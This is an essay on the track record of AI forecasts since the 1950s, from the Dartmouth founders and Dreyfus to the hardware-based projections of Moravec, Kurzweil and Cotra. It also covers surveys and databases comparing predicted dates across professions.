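Simon's most quoted forecast, made in 1960, is that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Many writers date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. It was wrong in 1980 and is still wrong for much physical work. But Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level machine intelligence, because in the same passage he discusses which jobs people would keep. That part of the forecast has been much more accurate than the famous sentence. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in handling rough, irregular surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services that need face-to-face contact.

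Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016, before this happened, but the forecast was not strictly wrong because he had said "may". In 1967 he wrote more boldly that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is 25 or 30 years, so this should have happened by some time between 1992 and 1997, but computers then could not hold an ordinary conversation or reliably recognise everyday objects in a photograph.

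A forecast with an even shorter time span appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Other researchers also accused Darrach of inventing quotations, and he made plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth.

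Minsky later said that at the time he had agreed with John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy giving such a range before 1977, so he could not confirm Minsky's memory. The quotation is too doubtful to count against Minsky, but his 1967 forecast appears in his own book, and it failed.

I. J. Good, who had made a guess in 1959, expected in 1962 that self-improving machines would cause an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his date back to 1994, give or take ten years, when he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity.

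| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computers with 10⁹ bits of storage | 2000 | Correct for home computers |
| | Machine fools 30% after five minutes | 2000 | True by 2025; up to 25 years early |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Chess champion | 1967 | True in 1997; 30 years early |
| | Important new theorem | 1967 | Arguably true in 1996; at least 29 years early |
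| | Music that critics value | 1967 | Arguably true in the 1990s; about 30 years early |
| | Most psychological theories are programs | 1967 | Not true |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can | 1980 | Not true of physical work |
| Good, 1962 | Explosive development in science | 1978 | Wrong when due |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | 1992–1997 | Wrong when due; disputed now |
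| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Wrong by at least 22 years |

### Why they expected fast progress

In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Claude Shannon (the founder of information theory) and Nathaniel Rochester (who had designed computers at IBM) proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they thought ten people could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in two months.

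Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, try to judge that proposal without hindsight and find it reasonable for its time. The four had long experience of reducing complicated problems to simple models and then extending the models. Computers were already doing calculations that had required highly skilled people, and nobody had shown that understanding an English sentence was harder. But the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected such a machine to think was assuming that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary for thought.

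Early programs seemed to support the optimists. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, by Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on logic. It searched for a chain of steps from known statements to the theorem and used rules of thumb to choose which steps to try. Simon and Newell expected the same approach to work on larger problems, given more rules and faster computers.

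Larger problems turned out to be different, partly because of the combinatorial explosion. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking two moves ahead for each side means examining about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, sequences of moves, and looking four moves ahead means examining 35⁸, or more than 2 trillion. A computer a thousand times faster can search only about one move further for each side. A program can use rules of thumb to discard most of the sequences, but rules that work in a small problem often fail in a larger one.

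Everyday tasks such as recognising a cup or following a conversation were also hard to program, because people do them without noticing how, so programmers could not write down the steps. Proving theorems feels hard to people, but it was relatively easy to program because it already consists of explicit steps. Researchers had judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it was for people, so they underestimated the difficulty of everyday tasks and overestimated that of proving theorems.

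Armstrong and colleagues also argue that people can often predict how long a project will take if it needs only steady work, but not if it needs a new idea. By 1977, McCarthy had come to think AI needed new ideas. He said that year that it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and estimated that it would take between five and 500 years. A range that wide almost certainly contains the right answer, but it gives little help in planning research.

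### What other computer scientists expected

The famous optimists were not typical of their field. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, surveyed computer scientists in 1972 and published the results in 1973. Only 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years and 42% thought it was more than 50 years away.

The first group's prediction had failed by 1992. By 2022, the fifty-year mark, no computer matched an adult across the full range of intellectual work, so the most pessimistic group was right. The median answer fell in the middle group, so the typical respondent was too optimistic, but by much less than Simon or Minsky. Michie did not ask how confident respondents were, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them.

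Some prominent researchers had expected slow progress even earlier. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but by 1963 he thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He correctly expected no spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells for a decade or two, unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. In 1961 he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which many components shared each function. Today's neural networks similarly spread their functions across many parameters, but they run on conventional digital chips.

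John Pierce, an electrical engineer who directed research at Bell Labs, was more sceptical still. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told him that his picture of computing was static and "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. He acknowledged that he was not an expert on computers, but over the next thirty years his caution proved more accurate than Minsky's confidence.

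Muehlhauser concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 but that later writers exaggerate it. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs such as R1 that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three dates for human-level machine intelligence published between 1971 and 1992, and all three came from extrapolating computing power. AI researchers had learned from the earlier failures, and in 1984 they coined the phrase "AI winter" to warn that inflated expectations could end in a collapse of support.

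### Dreyfus and Lighthill on the near term

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. In his view, early successes in AI research had repeatedly led to large claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He expected the optimism of 1965 to end the same way.

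Dreyfus argued that people use context to resolve ambiguities in language without following rules they could state, and that they notice what matters in a situation without first listing everything in it. The programs of the 1960s applied explicit rules to explicit facts, so he thought adding more rules would not give them these abilities.

Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's near-term predictions "astoundingly prescient", and Muehlhauser agrees that he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. None of them thinks this was obvious in 1965. Dreyfus had no background in computing, and his report contradicted nearly every leading figure in the field and compared them to alchemists.

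Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in 1968 with a memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He ridiculed Dreyfus for suggesting that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was right about this. Russell Andersson of Bell Labs had built a ping-pong robot by 1988, and in 2024 one from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against human players. A chess program also beat Dreyfus in 1967, two years after he had emphasised how badly such programs played. But ping-pong and chess were small parts of Dreyfus's case. Muehlhauser found that AI researchers hardly answered his main argument and often misrepresented it when they did.

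James Lighthill, an applied mathematician best known for his work on fluid flow, was an outsider too. Britain's Science Research Council asked him to review AI research and published his report in 1973. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and an area meant to connect the two, mostly by building robots. He expected the first two to keep progressing as parts of engineering and biology. He saw little future for general-purpose robots, and blamed the combinatorial explosion for the failure of general methods.

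Several respected scientists had written to Lighthill that a machine with all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and one more intelligent than people by 2000. He advised readers to compare such forecasts with how earlier ones had turned out. Neither machine had appeared by its date. Lighthill had also noticed that programs did best when programmers supplied a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject, and the expert systems that sold well in the 1980s were of this kind.

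McCarthy and Michie debated Lighthill on BBC television in 1973. McCarthy argued, there and in a published review, that Lighthill had left out the field's real subject, the study of intelligence itself, separate from useful automation and the brain. He conceded that AI research had serious weaknesses but denied that Lighthill had identified them. Michie defended his laboratory's robot, Freddy, which could find the parts of a wooden toy car in a heap and assemble them.

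McCarthy had a good reply to Lighthill's classification but not to his forecast. Modern language models suggest that there was a general subject to study, since they are neither copies of the brain nor automation for a single industry, but they came half a century after Lighthill's report. In 1968 McCarthy and Michie bet David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, that a computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and Papert later joined them. Levy won the bet in 1978 and did not lose a match to a computer until 1989.

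Lighthill's forecast may have been partly self-fulfilling. According to a history that Muehlhauser cites, the British government used the report to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities. But the British cuts cannot explain the slow progress elsewhere. Another historian describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years for AI as a whole, and American researchers did not build a general intelligence either.

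### Claims about what machines could never do

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that nothing could then be done "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent" and that in the long run researchers should look to "non-digital automata". If he meant that no digital computer could handle ambiguous, open-ended conversation, he was wrong, because the language models of 2025 do so on ordinary digital chips.

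Dreyfus's prediction can also be read more narrowly. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the rule-based methods of the day. On this reading he was right, since nobody reached human-level conversation with those methods. Language models learn from examples, and programmers don't give them explicit rules for understanding context. But his remark about non-digital machines fits the broader reading better, and Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that he was predicting a limit on AI progress.

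In 1980 John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, asked whether running a program could be enough to understand anything, and argued that it could not. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he gives answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. In his view, a computer running a program does only what he does in the room.

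Critics of Searle's Chinese room argument reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and room might understand Chinese even if the man does not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the argument an "intuition pump", which works only on people who share the intuition. The Turing tests of 2025 cannot settle the dispute, because Searle accepted from the start that a program without understanding might behave exactly like a person.

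Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extracted three predictions from Searle's paper and the intuitions behind it. The first was that philosophical progress on how symbols acquire meaning would help people design AI. The second was that the rule-based approach would fail. The third was that a project using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than an otherwise equal one using standard programs. In 2014 they judged the first two correct because researchers had abandoned the rule-based approach, and said it was too early to judge the third.

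That evidence supports only the prediction about rules. Researchers changed course mainly because neural networks performed better once they had enough data and computing power, and philosophical progress had little to do with it. The prediction about brain-like components now looks wrong, because neural networks borrow loosely from the brain's design but run as programs on standard chips. Searle had said that even a program simulating every nerve cell would not understand, so he could not count these networks as brain-like in the sense that mattered to him.

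Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, claimed to derive a limit on machine intelligence from logic. His books *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) develop an argument that the philosopher John Lucas had published in 1961. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to take any consistent system of formal rules that can express arithmetic and construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "there is no proof of G in this system". If the system could prove G, G would be false and the system would have proved a falsehood. So the system cannot prove G, which means G is true. Lucas and Penrose concluded that human minds are not machines, because people can see that G is true and the system cannot prove it. Penrose added that the brain must use undiscovered physics that no computer could simulate.

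The argument works only if people know that the system is consistent, because otherwise they cannot know that G is true. Nobody can check this for a program as complicated as a human mind would be, and human reasoning is often inconsistent anyway. Armstrong and colleagues find that Lucas's version makes a related hidden assumption, that a real program on a real machine would behave like an ideal logician and instantly know everything its rules imply.

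They also derive a weaker, testable prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI, but there has been little sign of this. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar used a theorem-proving program to check a proof of Gödel's result. If mathematical understanding cannot be computed, as Penrose claims, one would also expect computers to struggle with unfamiliar proofs. But in July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Penrose could reply that the models found the proofs without understanding them, but then his claim would be as untestable as Searle's.

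Keyes and Landauer also derived limits from theory, and theirs proved far more useful because they started from quantities that experimenters could measure, such as temperature and voltage. Penrose relied on a disputed claim about what human mathematicians can know, which his training in physics gave him no way to measure.

### Do philosophers forecast AI better?

A press report credited Stuart Armstrong with finding that philosophers had predicted AI more accurately than sociologists or even computer scientists. When readers asked for the evidence, Armstrong said he would have put it differently. He thought some philosophical arguments about AI were good, but forecasts of dates were all ungrounded. He added that philosophical arguments were generally not good, citing the many attempts to rule out AI with Gödel's theorem.

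The 2014 paper offers very few cases for the stronger claim, because philosophers made only two of the five famous predictions that Armstrong and colleagues examined. Dreyfus was right about the near term and, on the most natural reading, wrong about the limits of AI. Searle was not trying to forecast, so Armstrong and colleagues had to work out his predictions more than thirty years later. The other three predictions came from the Dartmouth group, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Steve Omohundro, who used philosophical arguments to predict how advanced AI would behave but whose expertise was in mathematics and machine learning.

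The philosophers' record looks worse when less successful outsiders are included. Lucas was a philosopher, and his argument from Gödel's theorem has not held up. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, relied on the same theorem in a 1961 book against AI. Muehlhauser stopped reading the book after four chapters and noted that Taube had not explained why the theorem would rule out intelligence in machines but not in human brains. People still discuss Dreyfus partly because he turned out to be right about the 1970s, while few remember Taube.

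The computer scientists Simon and Minsky also took the risk of naming dates, which everyone could check. The philosophers Dreyfus and Searle could not miss a date for human-level machine intelligence because they gave none. It would be fairer to compare Dreyfus with scientists and engineers who commented on the same question in the same decade. Shannon and Pierce already expected slow progress when Dreyfus published his report. In Michie's survey, 42% of the computer scientists chose the answer that proved correct.

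## Forecasts that derive machine intelligence from computing power

The founders of AI had no measured trend from which to calculate when machines would become intelligent. From the 1970s, some forecasters used the falling price of computing. They estimated how much computing the human brain does, then projected the price trend forward to find the year in which an affordable machine would match the brain.

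These three steps give a date only for the hardware. To predict when human-level machine intelligence will arrive, the forecaster must also assume that the right software will exist by that date or soon afterwards. This assumption gets little discussion in many versions of the argument, although no trend supports it.

The Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind. Moravec's hardware forecast was about right by the most generous measures, while Kurzweil's was several years too early by any measure. The main dates they predicted for machine intelligence are still in the future.

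### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec came to the problem through computer vision. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalls working on a robot that could see at Stanford in 1978. Its camera produced images of a million points. The computer took seconds to go through every point and hours to match the views from two eyes, whereas human vision does far more in a tenth of a second. John McCarthy, who led the laboratory, thought existing computers lacked only the right programs, but Moravec thought they were about a million times too slow.

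In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, Moravec (1998) starts his calculation with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programmers had written software that did a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which signals edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce each signal, so the retina's work is equivalent to 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

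In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec mentions an Apple laptop that cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS, or about 300 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS for $1,000 would take just over 18 doublings. Moravec believed that the doubling time had fallen from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. Starting from 1999, those doubling times give dates of about 2036, 2026 and 2017. He forecast that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

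This was his fourth attempt, and the earlier ones had used smaller estimates of the brain.

| Forecast made | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| | | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
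| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | In the 2020s |

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec explains the changes in his estimates. He based the first on the number of switching operations in the brain. In 1988 he scaled up from the retina by neuron count, and in 1998 by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He also recalled the price in his 1988 forecast as $10,000, but the book, *Mind Children*, gives $1,000 for 2030.

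The retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain because, as the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), it is flat, highly optimised and unusually regular. Sandberg made a rough estimate from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 10⁸ columns of neurons, joined by about 10¹⁴ links that each carry around 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting signals was a poor way to measure useful computation.

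If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by less than seven years, because a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings. These forecasts therefore depend far more on the rate of improvement than on the estimate of the brain.

### Kurzweil's faster schedule

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a machine of that speed to cost $4,000 in 2019, or about $6,000 after inflation. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶. The timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* puts the price of that speed at $1,000 in 2020.

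He and Moravec were not independent witnesses on price. The source list for Kurzweil's price chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, includes Moravec's data.

Kurzweil's 2005 book also gives a date of 2045 for what he called the singularity, a profound and disruptive change in human capability. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines would therefore do 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's new machines would have a billion times the power of all those brains. AI Impacts found no reason why the singularity should require a billion times that power, when machines would match all human brains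 over a decade earlier.

Kurzweil wrote that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and expected researchers to learn how to build the software by scanning the brain. He argued that scanning resolution was doubling every year, so they would understand the brain well enough by the late 2020s. AI Impacts objects that he never measured this progress in a way that shows the software would be ready on time. Language models have since come close to some of his targets without brain scans, so machine intelligence could arrive by his date through a different method than he expected.

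### What $1,000 has bought since 2017

Whether $1,000 buys as much computing power as a brain has depends on the precision of the operations counted, which is the number of bits used to store each number. A chip can do more operations per second at lower precision. Scientific programs generally use 32 or 64 bits, but neural networks often work well with 16, 8 or even 4.

The table shows the cost of computing on graphics processors, the chips that most AI researchers use. The figures are Nvidia's peak speeds divided by launch prices, and they exclude the cost of the rest of the computer. Shop prices have often been higher than launch prices.

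| Graphics card | Launch price | 32-bit operations per second per $1,000 | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti, 2017 | $699 | 16 trillion | Not accelerated | Not accelerated |
| RTX 3080, 2020 | $699 | 43 trillion | 170 trillion | 680 trillion |
| RTX 4090, 2022 | $1,599 | 52 trillion | 207 trillion | 826 trillion |
| RTX 5080, 2025 | $999 | 56 trillion | 225 trillion | 900 trillion |

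Moravec's 1998 target was 100 trillion operations per second. A $999 graphics card passed it in 16-bit arithmetic in 2018, and the RTX 5090 reached it in 32-bit arithmetic in 2025 for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. Both dates agree well with his forecast. But Moravec measured speed in MIPS on general-purpose processors, which are still far short of the target. A 16-core AMD processor that cost $749 in 2019 ran at about 750,000 MIPS on a common test, or about a hundredth of his target per $1,000.

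In 1988, Moravec forecast that $1,000 would buy 10 trillion operations per second by 2030. Measured by graphics cards, this came true by 2017. His supercomputer forecast also came true early. He notes that Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations per second in 2004.

Kurzweil's forecasts were too high at every precision in the table. In 2020, $1,000 bought about 1/230 of the 10¹⁶ operations per second he had predicted at 32 bits, 1/60 at 16 bits and 1/15 at 4 bits. Five years later, the 4-bit figure was still too low by a factor of 11. His 1999 forecast was also too high. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares it with an Apple iMac Pro that could do 11 trillion operations per second, about 1,000 times too slow. Graphics cards provide more computation for the money, but six of them for the same $6,000 would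 still have been about 30 times too slow at 16 bits.

Hardware has improved more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. Between 2017 and 2025, the number of 32-bit operations that $1,000 could buy doubled only about every 4.4 years. Most of the gain for AI came from using shorter numbers, a step designers cannot repeat many times. In 2000 Kurzweil answered doubts about his estimate of the brain's computing power by saying that even an error of a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by only nine years. At the recent 32-bit rate, the delay would be 44 years.

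Moravec's errors about intelligence are separate from any about hardware. In his 1998 preface, he expected robots with a lizard's sense of space by 2010, followed at ten-year intervals by robots comparable to mice, monkeys and humans, which puts human-level robots around 2040. In *Rise of the Robots* he gave 2050. Neither date has arrived, but the multipurpose robots he expected by 2010 did not appear on time, even though processors were fast enough by his estimates. Computers could hold conversations and solve hard mathematical problems before they could reliably tidy a kitchen, so he was also wrong to put humanlike reasoning last.

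### How people graded Kurzweil's other predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book also lists many predictions about daily life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He combined the first two groups to get a score of 86%.

Independent graders gave Kurzweil about half that score. Armstrong and colleagues split the same material into 172 statements, and nine of the 18 people who volunteered to grade them did, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*. Each graded statements in a random order, and one graded all 172. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 assessments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and they could not classify 11%. Armstrong and colleagues found the 42% rated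 "true" or "weakly true" impressive because many of the predictions were specific.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 graders making 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019* reported that the graders judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and were undecided on about 10%. All the graders rejected five predictions, including routine phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. They rated highly Kurzweil's forecast that privacy would remain a major political issue despite nearly unbreakable encryption.

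Some of the errors were in timing. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and meetings would be remote by 2019. This arguably came true in 2020, but because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42% comes more from how each side interpreted the predictions than from generous dates. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also counted a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye, because a few such products existed. Generous dates explain little of the gap. Kurzweil used the "essentially correct" category for predictions that he thought would come true within a few years, but he would still have scored 78% without it, and the volunteers also allowed two extra years.

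A comment in *Assessing Kurzweil* says that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y or Y at least once. The two sides also divided the text differently. A reader who required every part of a prediction to be right suggested an accuracy of 10% to 20%, and Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. Many of the predictions depend on the same trend in computing, so 147 of them provide much less evidence than 147 unrelated forecasts would.

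### The Turing test bet

Kurzweil's most important AI forecast, that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029, is easier to check. He has made this forecast since 1999, and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet against it in *Bet 1* (2002). The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on a demanding test. According to the rules in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor*, three judges each interview the computer and three people by typed messages, spending two hours on each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it as at least as human as two of the three people. The Turing tests that language models passed in 2025 were much shorter, so judges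 had far less time to notice contradictions or set unusual problems.

The bet remains open. In September 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus page *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. In May 2026 Kurzweil still expected an AI to pass the test in 2029, or possibly sooner, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*. If he wins, he will have predicted the date correctly thirty years ahead, although he got the price of the hardware wrong.

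### From the brain's speed to the cost of training

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied Moravec's method to the fastest supercomputers. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he estimated that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and expected computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts were correct, as IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005 and its Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018.

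Bostrom also made a case that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the century, though he gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. That date has not yet passed, but a computer as powerful as Moravec estimated the brain to be has existed since 2005 without producing human-level machine intelligence, so software has lagged behind the first suitable hardware by 21 years.

Kurzweil's 1999 book influenced Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. By 2011 Legg was giving a probability distribution for human-level AI with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. In 2023 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028. Few AI forecasters have kept the same date for so long. 2025 has passed, but a 50% forecast cannot be right or wrong on its own.

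Comparing a machine's speed to the brain's doesn't account for the computation needed to train a language model. LLaMa-3.1-405B uses about 3 × 10¹² operations per second to produce four words or parts of words a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. But Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, which would have taken a machine running at Moravec's figure 12,000 years.

Moravec had partly foreseen this. In 1998 he suggested that factories would train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, and then copy the results. Even a computer that powerful would have needed 12 years to train Meta's model.

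In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast when AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, which she called transformative AI. She based her forecast on the computation needed for training rather than on the brain's speed. Her simplest estimate multiplied 10¹⁵ operations per second, her figure for the brain, by the 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) in which a person grows up and learns, giving 10²⁴ operations. Her highest estimate was the computation done by all nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She based the estimates in between on how much data a neural network of the brain's size might need.

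Cotra weighted each estimate, then projected the price of computing, companies' spending and improvements in training methods to reach a median date of about 2050. Her range of 17 powers of ten shows how little anyone knew about how much computing would be needed, but unlike Moravec and Kurzweil, she turned that uncertainty into probabilities for each year.

In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research might be enough to start the change. In a 2023 discussion she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs. Her median had moved 14 years earlier in three years, although the 2023 question was slightly different.

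The largest training runs had reached about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is 500 times Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime, which she had given only 5% of the weight, but far below the 10³² or more that her main estimates required with 2020 methods. She had assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two or three years, but Epoch AI found in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Cotra's early forecast therefore underestimated how fast software would improve, which Moravec and Kurzweil had no good way to measure.

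### Whether computing power is enough

Moravec's main evidence that computing power sets the pace of AI was that progress stalled from 1960 to 1990, while researchers' machines stayed at about 1 MIPS. Once faster machines arrived, programs began to read handwriting, recognise speech and drive on roads.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the 1998 commentary that these were the fields where speed was most likely to matter. Many researchers had deliberately avoided them to work on problems they thought needed more knowledge, and Hanson saw no reason to expect faster machines to solve those problems. He also noted that if computing power were all that mattered, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers.

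Moravec accepted part of this. In his example, 1,000 researchers would achieve AI in year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of them would give each of the remaining 125 eight times the computing power, and AI could arrive in year 17, but only if those 125 could make all the necessary discoveries by then. He doubted that a very small group could do enough trial and error, so even he thought computing power was necessary but not sufficient.

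Events since 2012 support him more than his critics. That year three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network, AlexNet, on two graphics cards for less than a week, and it recognised objects in photographs far better than rival programs. Similar networks had existed since the 1980s, so faster chips and a large collection of labelled images accounted for much of the improvement. Training computation has since grown about a billionfold, and each large increase has brought abilities that smaller models lacked. Epoch AI's researchers attributed between 60% and 95% of the improvement in language models to this growth in computation.

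But most of this growth came from companies using many more chips for much longer, a source that Moravec had ruled out. Cheaper chips contributed a factor of only about 70 since AlexNet, even at 16-bit precision. Moravec had argued in 1998 that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to create one artificial human when millions of real ones were available, so AI would have to wait for $1,000 machines. Companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model because they can copy it and sell its work to millions of people at once.

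## How predicted dates for machine intelligence differ between professions

Most forecasts of human-level machine intelligence are for dates that have not yet arrived, so nobody knows yet which profession's forecasts are the most accurate. But researchers can already measure how much the professions disagree. Disagreement also sets a minimum on error. If two groups give typical dates 50 years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more. Agreement is weaker evidence about accuracy, because both groups can make the same mistake.

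Researchers who work on general-purpose AI expect it sooner than other AI researchers do, and people outside the field have tended to give even later dates. But the wording of the question has often affected the predicted dates more than the respondents' profession has.

### A database of 95 predictions

The first large comparison used predictions that people had chosen to publish. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an American organisation concerned with advanced AI, searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

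Armstrong reduced each statement to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, so "between 2000 and 2025" would become 2012. If a forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions about machines well short of human level or far beyond it, because the two kinds were about equally common. Phrases such as "during this century" took more judgement because they can mean either a range or a deadline.

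The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. The most common forecast, made in 34 of the 95 predictions, put AI 16 to 25 years in the future. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that a failed prediction will not hurt the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala called the evidence for this habit weak. They also tested and rejected the idea that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. Of 55 predictions by people whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

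Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts". About a third of the expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the non-expert ones. The graphs of the two groups looked almost identical, and the graph of 15 predictions that had already failed was similar. They concluded that expertise added nothing to these forecasts.

The comparison with failed predictions was weak because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which excludes nearly all long-range predictions.

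### The misread column

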